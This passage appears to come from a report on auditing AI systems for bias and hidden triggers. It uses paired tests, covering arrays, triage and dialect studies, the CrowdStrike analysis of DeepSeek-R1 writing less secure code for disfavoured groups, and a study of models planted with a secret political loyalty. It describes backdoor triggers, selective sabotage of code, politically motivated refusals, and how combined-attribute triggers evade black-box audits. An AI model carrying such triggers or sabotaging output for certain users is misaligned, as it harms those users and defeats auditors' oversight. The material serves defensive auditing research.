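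The scribe example is one of these exceptions. When the notes are independent, 78% of the pairs agree because most notes include the weight loss. But the auditor still needs about 690 pairs, the same number of notes per company as without pairing. Pairing helps only if the two notes agree more often than unrelated notes would. In an example from Stata's manual with 100 pairs and a gap of 10 points, power rises from 35% when the correlation within pairs is 0.2 to 87% when it is 0.8.

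Unmatched designs have practical advantages when the subjects are people. An employer who receives two very similar applications may become suspicious, and two applicants for the same vacancy compete with each other. Neither problem arises with a model that keeps no memory between sessions, so auditors of such models can usually match without these drawbacks. Using the same script for both companies also ensures that neither gets harder consultations than the other, even if the outcomes are uncorrelated.

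An unmatched design can be better when an audit includes human decisions. Suppose an auditor wants to know how doctors correct a scribe's drafts. A doctor who sees two nearly identical consultations will probably remember the first while editing the second, so it would be better to give each doctor one version, chosen at random, and recruit more doctors. The same applies to an AI system that remembers earlier sessions.

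### Triggers that fire most of the time

The large numbers of pairs above are needed to detect graded effects, which change an outcome by a few points. A planted trigger may have a much larger effect. Suppose a scribe leaves out the weight loss in 70% of consultations in which the patient names company B, and never omits it otherwise. If the auditor has chosen the right attribute, five pairs will show the omission at least once with a probability of 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵).

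One omission is weak evidence if the scribe also makes occasional mistakes. If it makes ordinary omissions in 10% of notes, the chance of at least one in five notes is 41%. The auditor should therefore run more pairs after a first omission. In an exact McNemar test, six discordant pairs are enough for significance if they all go the same way. If the trigger causes an omission 70% of the time and there are no other omissions, ten pairs have an 85% chance of producing at least six discordant pairs.

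Correcting for 50 attributes raises the requirement to 11 discordant pairs in the same direction, which 20 pairs per attribute would produce 95% of the time. The auditor could test all 50 attributes with 1,000 pairs, compared with more than 30,000 for the 5-point gap. The main problem is then whether the trigger is among the 50, and statistical power is a minor one. Searching without such a list can take far more testing.

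If the pairs show nothing, the auditor can still calculate how common the behaviour might be. If the trigger fires with probability p, the chance of seeing no omission in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After 300 pairs without an omission, the auditor can be 95% confident that the trigger fires less than 1% of the time. After 60 such pairs, the upper limit on that rate is 5%, which would only just rule out a saboteur who made the trigger fire one time in twenty.

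The limit applies only to the attributes and cases in the test. If all 300 pairs use one script about a 58-year-old and swap insurer A for insurer B, the limit does not cover older patients, patients with other symptoms, or patients who name insurer C. An auditor who draws 300 scripts at random from a clinic's usual consultations can extend the limit to that clinic's consultations in general, but only for those two insurers. Running the insurer test another thousand times would not detect a trigger based on the patient's employer.

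## Names, labels and social facts: choosing which attributes to vary

Young and Matthews varied only the patient's race and sex. A system that treats patients of every race and sex equally may still respond to where they live, who insures them or when they arrive. An audit's result therefore depends on which attributes the auditor chooses, and on the names, labels or speech that convey them.

### Eighteen attributes in emergency triage

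Emergency departments in the United States commonly rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate 352 real visits by children. They then added one phrase at a time, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", and checked whether the rating changed. The 39 phrases covered 18 attributes. They told the models to ignore such facts unless the case itself showed that the facts affected urgency.

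The researchers first ran the cases five times to check whether the ratings were stable. One model gave the same rating all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, so they dropped it. Seven of the other nine never changed an answer.

Phrases about race or language changed 72% of the ratings from the medical model MedGemma-27B-Text-IT and 19% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller general model. They changed 5% of the ratings from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained on triage cases. The three models ranked in the same order on 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook.

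The table shows how some of the phrases changed the ratings from the original Qwen2.5-7B.

| Phrase added | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Safe home | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Safety concerns at home | 1.7% | 33.0% |

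The two race phrases had nearly the same effect, but the two housing phrases pushed the ratings in opposite directions, which an audit limited to race would have missed. The phrase about safety concerns had the largest effect on this model, but such concerns may be a good reason to see a child sooner, so the researchers did not count that effect as clear evidence of bias.

In the copy trained on triage cases, a phrase describing an overnight or weekend surge in patients had the largest effect. It changed 13.4% of ratings, mostly to less urgent, although a surge does not change how ill a child is. Young and Matthews cite another triage audit in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

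Aljohani and colleagues compared each case containing a phrase with the same case without one. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the extra line of text can change the answer regardless of what it says. Adding that the patient spoke English changed 19% of the original Qwen model's ratings. An auditor should instead compare two phrases of similar length, such as "stable housing" and "unstable housing", so that both versions of the case contain the extra line.

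The researchers also checked that the models could respond to facts that *should* matter. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the trained copy rated every case as more urgent, so its low sensitivity to social facts did not come from ignoring everything they added. An auditor of a scribe could make a similar check by adding a symptom to the script and confirming that it appears in the note.

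### The same attribute conveyed in different ways

The triage audit used explicit labels, but a patient may reveal the same attribute through a name or a way of speaking. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice, and conveyed the user's race through a label, a first name, a record of earlier chats, or a translation of the request into African American English.

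For each prompt, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues. For Black users, the shifts from names and labels had a correlation of about 0.84, where 1 would mean that they followed the same pattern. The correlation between dialect and the other cues was only about 0.49.

The way the prompt conveyed the user's race affected the answers more than which race it conveyed. Changing the race but not the type of cue gave a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups, while changing the type of cue but not the race gave a correlation of 0.66.

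The choice of cue could even reverse the apparent bias. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32% of the time. The majority is not necessarily right, but the disagreement shows that one cue cannot represent all the ways people reveal their race.

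Models often fail to infer an attribute from indirect cues such as names or dialect. In one study, when asked to identify the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of Black users from labels, 9% to 36% from names (depending on the list) and about 10% from dialect. A test that uses names may therefore find no gap because the model did not connect the name with a group.

Cues also carry other information. A translation into dialect changes the grammar, and a record of earlier chats adds new topics. The model OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other two models' advice, so it was apparently responding to the language itself. Dialect speakers would receive different advice whether the model was responding to inferred race or to language, but the explanation matters to a developer trying to fix the problem.

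To test an AI medical scribe, the auditor should use cues that occur in real consultations, such as a spoken name, an accent or an entry in the patient's record. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues, reporting each result separately, and checking how strongly each cue leads the model to infer the group. The auditor should run this check in a separate session, because asking about the patient's race during the test could change the result.

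### Dialect bias and what later studies found

Varying dialect had already exposed a bias in older models that direct questions missed. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4. They adapted the "matched guise" method from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The models received tweets in African American English or standard American English and judged the people who wrote them. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, and the prompts never mentioned race.

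In one experiment, the models decided from only a tweet whether a defendant was guilty. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In another, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of convicted murderers who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. But when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were all positive. Training with human feedback had improved the models' answers to direct questions without clearly reducing their prejudice against the dialect.

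*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar split in 19 newer models. Every model judged people with Black names more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But they all judged writers of African American English less hireable than writers of standard English, by an average of 31 points. An auditor who used only names would have concluded that the models favoured Black applicants.

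Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors look for most often and left the others in place. However, the name and dialect tests are not exactly comparable. Unlike a name, dialect changes the writing itself, so in the dialect test the model may be judging the prose as well as the person.

Labels can also increase a model's bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when the models saw both versions together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. This differs from Hofmann and colleagues' earlier result, perhaps because their direct questions named a racial group without showing any text in dialect.

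Anyone who translates a script into a dialect needs native speakers to check it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used a language model to write Nigerian versions of 260 sentences, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. The sentences still reflect what a model has learned about the dialect, which may differ from how people speak.

### Why one name per group is not enough

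A name can have associations unrelated to the group it represents, as the low pain ratings for Greg Baker showed in Young and Matthews' audit. Auditors who use only one name per group cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the group.

Suppose the names within each group vary in their effect with a standard deviation of ν. If the auditor uses k names for each of two groups, this variation alone gives the estimated gap a standard error of

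ν × √(2/k).

If ν is 3 percentage points, the standard error is 4.2 points with one name per group, 1.9 with five and 0.6 with fifty. Running the same two names another thousand times would not reduce the 4.2-point error.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used five names for each combination of four races and two sexes. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. When they repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time, no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations, so no single name was responsible for the outcome.

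Vohra and Ravikiran took their main question, which they fixed before collecting data, from an earlier study of charitable aid. In that study, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. For hiring, a follow-up with more rankings ruled out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier study, but the lending and triage tests were not precise enough to do so.

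Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect of the names, although the estimates were too uncertain to be sure that the effect of position was larger. If an auditor always listed the same group first, this advantage could look like bias in that group's favour, so auditors should rotate the order.

Another weakness of side-by-side tests is that models can often recognise them. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But when asked what such a request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias. The equal rankings are therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat applicants in ordinary use.

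The researchers avoided this problem by giving the four applicants different qualifications and rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of qualification. The models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. Someone auditing a scribe could similarly mix the paired recordings with consultations about other illnesses.

Rotation must be complete, with every name used on every base case, so that differences between cases are not mistaken for effects of the name. In a side experiment on prompt wording, the schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The penalty shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

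### Four ways to build the list

Auditors cannot vary every fact about a patient, but they can look in several places for attributes to test. The table gives an example for a scribe, with five attributes from each place.

| Starting point | Attributes to vary |
|---|---|
| Legally protected groups | Sex, age, race, religion, disability |
| Information the scribe receives | Insurer, postcode, clinician's name, telephone or in-person visit, time of day |
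| Who would gain from a different note | Employer pays staff medical costs, patient is claiming for a workplace injury, takes a drug made by the supplier's sponsor, is in a drug trial, plans to complain about the clinic |
| Complaints and logs | Patient uses an interpreter, switches languages, brings a relative who speaks for them, has a psychiatric history, has come repeatedly with the same problem |

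**Legally protected groups** are the natural place to start, because unequal treatment of them may be unlawful and earlier audits provide cues to reuse and results to compare against. The auditor should test for bias in both directions. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a hiring study in which 11 models rated women and racial minorities slightly above White men. However, developers are likely to have tested the same groups, and a saboteur could choose a different attribute. Protected groups also leave out insurers, employers and most other commercial interests.

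**The system's inputs** limit the search, since a trigger can respond only to information that reaches the system. The auditor can ask the supplier for the system prompt and a list of every field that accompanies a recording. This is particularly useful against a trigger in ordinary code, which might check whether a field contains a certain value. But a test account may leave those fields blank, and then the trigger would never fire. The supplier could also leave a field off the list, and patients mention many facts that no field records, such as the name of an employer when explaining a back injury.

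**Asking who would gain** can reveal attributes that no anti-discrimination law covers, and it also suggests what to measure. An insurer might gain if the scribe omitted symptoms that lead to expensive tests, so the auditor would score those symptoms first. In Practice Fusion's case, the question would have pointed to companies that sold opioids. But a learned association may benefit nobody, and outsiders may not know about a private payment or a grudge. The motive might also be political, which is the assumption behind the choice of attributes in the tests of DeepSeek-R1.

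**Complaints and logs** can suggest attributes the auditor would not have guessed. A hospital might notice that doctors add missing symptoms to notes more often at one clinic, or after consultations with an interpreter. These are only leads, because the patients and consultations may differ in other ways, and a search through hundreds of patterns will find some by chance. The auditor should test each lead with new paired recordings. Complaints and logs are least useful when the harm is hard to see, because patients cannot complain about omissions from notes they have not read, and doctors will not correct omissions they do not notice.

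If the main concern is a planted trigger, the system's inputs and who might benefit deserve the most attention, because a saboteur needs a signal the system can detect and a reason to use it. Protected groups and complaints are more useful for finding learned associations, which tend to follow patterns in the training data.

### Triggers that combine attributes

A list can contain the right attributes and still miss a trigger that needs two of them together. Suppose a scribe omits the weight loss from 10% of notes, but from 73% when the patient is over 65 *and* has insurance from company B.

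| | Aged 58 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 10% | 10% |
| **Company B** | 10% | 73% |

An auditor who started with a 58-year-old insured by company A and changed only the insurer or only the age in each test would find nothing, no matter how many tests they ran.

With a factorial design, the auditor can calculate the insurer's effect at each age and subtract one from the other: (73 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 63 points. This difference, called an interaction, would be zero if the insurer had the same effect at both ages.

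With a longer list, the auditor can set the other attributes at random for each pair, keep them the same in both members, and change only the insurer. About half the pairs would then involve an older patient, and the average effect of the insurer would be 31.5 points, which is still easy to detect. In general, if a trigger needs k yes/no attributes and changes the outcome by δ when all are present, the average effect of any one of them is

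δ / 2^(k−1).

Each additional attribute halves the average effect and so roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The 63-point effect would average about 16 points with three attributes and about 1 point with seven.

### Covering many combinations with few inputs

Twenty yes/no attributes have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Testing all of them is impractical for a scribe, but software engineers have a shortcut called a *covering array*, a set of inputs in which every combination of values for any two attributes appears at least once. Here is one for four attributes.

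| Input | Company B | Over 65 | Interpreter | Telephone visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Pick any two columns, and all four possibilities (no/no, no/yes, yes/no and yes/yes) appear somewhere. Five inputs do the work of 16.

The saving grows with the list. According to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, the minimum number of inputs for k yes/no attributes is the smallest n for which

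C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the brackets around n/2 mean rounding up. Seven inputs can cover up to C(6, 4) = 15 attributes, and eight can cover up to C(7, 4) = 35. Twenty attributes therefore need eight inputs, which together contain all 760 two-way combinations.

To build the array, the auditor sets every attribute to "no" in the first input, so every pair of attributes is no/no there. The auditor then sets each attribute to "yes" in four of the remaining seven inputs, using a different set of four for each attribute. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so every pair is yes/yes in at least one input. Because the sets differ, each also contains an input that the other lacks, so every pair is yes/no in at least one input and no/yes in at least one other.

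*New Covering Array Numbers* (2017) reports that engineers have also used covering arrays to detect hardware Trojans, malicious circuits hidden in a chip. Finding them resembles searching for a planted trigger. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that Patel and colleagues have applied the same kind of design to tests for discrimination. The method can include logical rules, which an auditor could use to exclude implausible patient profiles, such as a retired person with a new workplace injury.

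### Why including a trigger may not reveal it

A covering array guarantees that the triggering combination appears, but not that the auditor will notice its effect. In the array of eight inputs, some two-way combinations appear only once. If the scribe omits the weight loss 73% of the time when the trigger is present, a single run of an input with the trigger has a 27% chance of including the weight loss and so not revealing the problem.

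Ordinary mistakes can also look like triggered behaviour. A scribe with no trigger and a 10% omission rate has a 57% chance of at least one omission in eight runs, so a single omission doesn't show that any combination of attributes in that input caused it.

Repetition solves both problems when the effect is large. If the auditor runs each of the eight inputs 20 times, an input that contains the trigger should produce about 15 omissions, and the others about 2 each. This takes only 160 runs. A rise in the omission rate from 10% to 15% would increase the average from 2 omissions to 3, which is too small a difference to detect with 20 runs.

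The auditor still has to find out which attributes are responsible, because each input contains 190 pairs of attributes. The auditor can reverse one attribute of the suspicious input at a time and run each new version 20 times, which takes another 400 runs. The omission rate should fall back to about 10% when the reversed attribute is one of the two in the trigger, and stay high otherwise. All of these runs should use the same script, since a harder script could also produce more omissions.

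Covering arrays can also include larger combinations, and 15 inputs are enough to cover every three-way combination of 12 attributes. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that most software failures depend on one or two factors and that it has seen none that needed more than six. That is reassuring about accidental faults, but a saboteur can choose a larger combination on purpose.

Suppose the trigger requires specific values of seven of the 20 attributes. Seven yes/no attributes have 128 possible combinations of values, and the array of eight inputs can include at most eight of them. If the auditor instead ran 1,000 inputs with every attribute set at random, the audit would almost certainly set off the trigger, but the overall omission rate would barely change. About eight inputs would contain the trigger, and they would produce about six omissions, compared with about 99 ordinary omissions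 in the rest.

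## DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words in coding requests

An auditor with a good guess about the trigger can skip most of the search. The American security company CrowdStrike had such a guess about DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike tested whether R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) concludes that it did, but the published figures support this less firmly than the headlines suggested.

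### Fifty tasks and 121 system prompts

The researchers compiled 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The plain system prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The other 120 versions added an irrelevant phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each of the 6,050 combinations five times, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. They ran the raw model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

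An AI judge scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 randomly chosen responses, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. But 85 ratings are fewer than one per wording, so they cannot show whether the judge was stricter with code for Tibetans or Uyghurs. The code itself can reveal the customer, as in a follow-up test where R1 built a web app called "Uyghurs Unchained".

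R1's responses contained severe flaws 19% of the time when the prompt had no added words. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt included a statement that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed larger differences.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some refusals, R1's written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes with pieces of code.

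### What "50%" means

CrowdStrike reports in its summary that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws by "up to 50%". This is a relative increase: the rate rose from 19% to 27.2% for the Tibetan system, which is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Nearly 73% of the responses for that system had no severe flaw, so the 50% figure does not mean that half the code was insecure. VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, also misdescribes the measurement, because the judge gave each response a single score and did not count bugs.

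### Testing the headline figure

Each wording had 50 × 5 = 250 responses. If the responses were independent, the difference between 19% and 27.2% would give a z of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. That would be moderate evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only this wording, but it tested 120. If none of them had an effect, about two would show a rise this large by chance. The Bonferroni threshold for 120 comparisons is about 0.0004, which a wording would reach only if at least about 33% of its responses were flawed.

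The two prompts also differ in more than the mention of Tibet, because only one mentions an industrial control system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 Washington Post report that allows a closer comparison. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system but no place, 22.8% of responses were flawed. If the figures come from the same data, adding Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 percentage points. With 250 responses per prompt, chance could easily produce a 4.4-point difference (z is about 1.1).

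These calculations treat the responses as unrelated, although both wordings used the same 50 tasks. Comparing the wordings task by task could give a stronger result, but CrowdStrike did not publish results by task.

Pooling responses across settings could strengthen the evidence much more. The published list is consistent with 12 general settings, such as a bank or a healthcare provider, each combined with nine places or groups, plus 13 named organisations, which gives 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 wordings. One setting and one place are blank. Each place or group would appear in 3,000 responses, enough for a rise of about 3 points to be significant even after correcting for comparisons of the eight non-blank places and groups.

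CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure. This claim may refer to pooled results, but the published account names no statistical test and gives no pooled rates. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had selected its most striking results, because the company gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers.

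### When the model refuses some requests

The highest published rate of unsafe responses is 42.1%, for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State militant group. R1 refused 61% of requests for the group, so this is presumably a percentage of only the responses in which it wrote code. If there were about 97 of those, the difference from 22.8% gives a z of about 3.6, just enough to remain significant after correction for 120 comparisons.

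Refusals can also raise the measured flaw rate, because the remaining responses may come from harder tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with flaws in 10% of responses, and half are hard, with flaws in 28%. The overall rate is 19%. If the model refuses 90% of the easy requests and none of the hard ones, it refuses 45% of all requests. The flaw rate in the remaining code rises to 26%, even though the model writes no worse code for any task.

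An auditor can avoid this by comparing only tasks that the model answered under both wordings and reporting refusals as a separate outcome. The Tibet figure does not have this problem because, according to the Post, R1 refused outright only for the Islamic State and Falun Gong. The refusals are the clearest evidence in the study that R1 responded to the customer's identity. The rise from almost no refusals to 45% is far too large to be chance, and Western models showed no such rise for Falun Gong.

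### How Chinese content rules narrowed the search

CrowdStrike could infer likely triggers from Chinese rules for generative AI, which require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) lists subjects that Chinese models commonly restrict, including Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. CrowdStrike's researchers acknowledged that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate and therefore to prove.

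A hypothesis like this also gives the audit more statistical power. An auditor could decide in advance to pool all the sensitive customers and compare them with all the others. This single test would use thousands of responses on each side and would not need a correction for 120 tests.

The hypothesis also suggests controls. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers with those of other, mostly Western, models. R1's answers diverged significantly on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive subjects in American politics. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not diverge on the China questions. Anyone repeating CrowdStrike's test should therefore report which copy of the model they used and who hosted it.

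The hypothesis also limited the search. CrowdStrike's list contained eight places and groups, nearly all politically charged, so the experiment could not have revealed worse code for customers in a country not on the list, such as Bolivia.

### A failed replication

On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, described four attempts to reproduce the effect. All of them failed:

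- With two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, R1 answered 20 tasks five times each. An AI judge found no noticeable difference in security.
- Replacing the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws made no difference.
- R1 solved general programming problems normally, even with prompts much more hostile to the Chinese government. In one set of problems, it began refusing only when the prompt called the customer part of a "terrorist group".
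- On 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public security test, a program checked the code for known kinds of flaw. Again there was no noticeable difference.

The fourth attempt is particularly useful because it did not rely on an AI judge. But these tests could easily have missed an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 responses per wording would have only about a 28% chance of detecting the difference, and one with 282 would have about a 64% chance. Detecting the smaller rise from 22.8% to 27.2% with 80% power would take about 1,500 independent pairs.

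Another problem with the first attempt was that the judge found flaws in about 85% of responses even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A reader who examined the code agreed that much of it was insecure, so the high rate may not be due to an overly strict judge. The researchers said they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter. Their results are a reason to doubt that the effect is large and easy to reproduce, but they do not rule it out.

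### Tests of later models in 2026

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using system prompts in the format CrowdStrike had used. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), gives the change in a vulnerability score when the prompt described the code as being for a US government agency.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
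|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Booz Allen summarised this as three of four Chinese models writing more vulnerable code for the US government. Kimi showed no effect, however, and DeepSeek's newer model showed almost none. The company published no significance tests, and because of refusals it scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, that would be fewer than eight scored responses for each combination. Claude's score changed by 18% in the customer's favour, almost as large a change as MiniMax's. If chance caused Claude's change, it could also have caused MiniMax's. If Claude's change was real, the American model also responds to the customer's identity.

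Some of Booz Allen's other tests used longer descriptions of the user. The American engineer worked for a defence contractor under US security standards, and the Chinese engineer worked for a named company under Chinese ones. A difference in the results could come from the employer or the standards as easily as from the country.

Booz Allen's refusal tests had a better control. The company asked models for tools to help US agencies act against China, then for the same tools with Russia as the target. If a model refuses only the first request, a general unwillingness to help the US government can't explain the refusal. Booz Allen wrote that the Chinese models refused every request targeting China and accepted every one targeting Russia, but its own chart shows average refusal rates of at most 80%.

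Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, tested Qwen3-Coder again in October. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely, in relative terms, to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor". The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) reports in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* that attacks succeeded against 70% of the American contractor's apps and 59% of the Chinese contractor's. An auditor would need about 300 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size.

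This pair is cleaner than CrowdStrike's because both prompts name the same kind of customer and differ only in nationality. The result is also in the same direction as Booz Allen's largest one. But Hirundo publishes a modified version of Qwen3-Coder that it says removes the problem, so it has an interest in showing the problem exists. As of 1 November 2026, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

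The tests of Qwen3-Coder do not confirm the finding about R1, because they concern a different customer. R1 wrote its most secure code for American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. If both better and worse code for Americans count as support for a political hypothesis, almost any result will confirm it. Auditors should therefore state whether they expect better or worse code for each customer before they run the test.

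### Inferring intention from a difference

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's political line might have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association might have made its code less secure.

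The Post's experts also suggested that DeepSeek might have sabotaged the code on government orders, or that the training data might contain lower-quality code from regions such as Tibet. Another possibility they raised was that the model might have produced flawed code without being instructed to, because it associated the region with rebellion. A Slashdot commenter proposed a simpler cause, that any odd, irrelevant detail in a request worsens the model's output.

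Under each explanation, the Tibetan customer would get worse code, so testing more pairs of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right. Other comparisons could rule some of them out.

| Explanation | Further comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor training data from the region | A politically neutral place with few programmers | Gap appears there too |
| Distraction | An equally odd but neutral customer, such as a film crew | Gap appears there too |
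| Side effect of political training | A copy of the model without that training | Gap disappears |
| Deliberate sabotage, added during political training | A copy of the model without that training | Gap disappears |

The last two rows predict the same result. Hirundo ran a version of this comparison on Qwen3-Coder by retraining it to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. This suggests the gaps came from the model's weights, but the retraining could have removed either a side effect or a planted trigger. A copy retrained for as long on unrelated material would be a useful control, because if its gaps also closed, the political content might be irrelevant.

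R1's written reasoning is another possible source of evidence. One trace that CrowdStrike quoted describes Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and discusses whether helping might be against R1's policies, which helps explain the refusals. CrowdStrike quoted no trace containing a plan to weaken the code, but an association can affect a model's output without appearing in its written reasoning.

As in the Practice Fusion case, evidence of intent would have to come from internal records. Chinese rules require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so some relevant records may exist. DeepSeek had not replied to the Post's questions when the newspaper published its report.

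Some readers still inferred that the flaws were intentional. Uren cites Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who told Politico that the research showed the Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against American security. Booz Allen acknowledged that it had no proof the flaws were deliberate, but still recommended banning the Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. In October 2026 the US government told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and China criticised the decision, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

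If a model writes insecure code for a software buyer's customers, the buyer can reject it without knowing the cause. The cause matters more when a test finds no problem and the buyer relies on that result. If the insecure code is a side effect of political training, it will probably follow politically sensitive words, so a list like CrowdStrike's is a sensible place to look, but a saboteur could choose a trigger that isn't on the list.

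## Models trained to favour one politician: testing without knowing the trigger

CrowdStrike could use published Chinese rules to guess which words might affect DeepSeek-R1, but an auditor looking for a saboteur's trigger would have no such guide. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. They planted a trigger in several language models, so they knew what a successful audit should find. They then ran black-box tests with different amounts of prior knowledge about the trigger.

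### What the models did

The researchers trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All three favoured the same politician, whom the paper does not name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in ways that would help this politician, the models encouraged harmful action. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The researchers call this a narrow secret loyalty.

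In 200 new conversations that met both conditions, each model activated about 70% of the time (95% confidence interval about 63% to 76%). When the conversation concerned the right politician but the user had no extreme views, or had extreme views against him, the models activated in only 3 to 5 of 200 conversations. When the user had extreme views but supported someone else, they activated in at most 1 of 100. An AI judge labelled the conversations. The researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 45. The other five were all wrongly labelled as activations, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

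This trigger combines two attributes, so an auditor who swapped politicians in ordinary political conversations would find nothing.

### Five levels of knowledge

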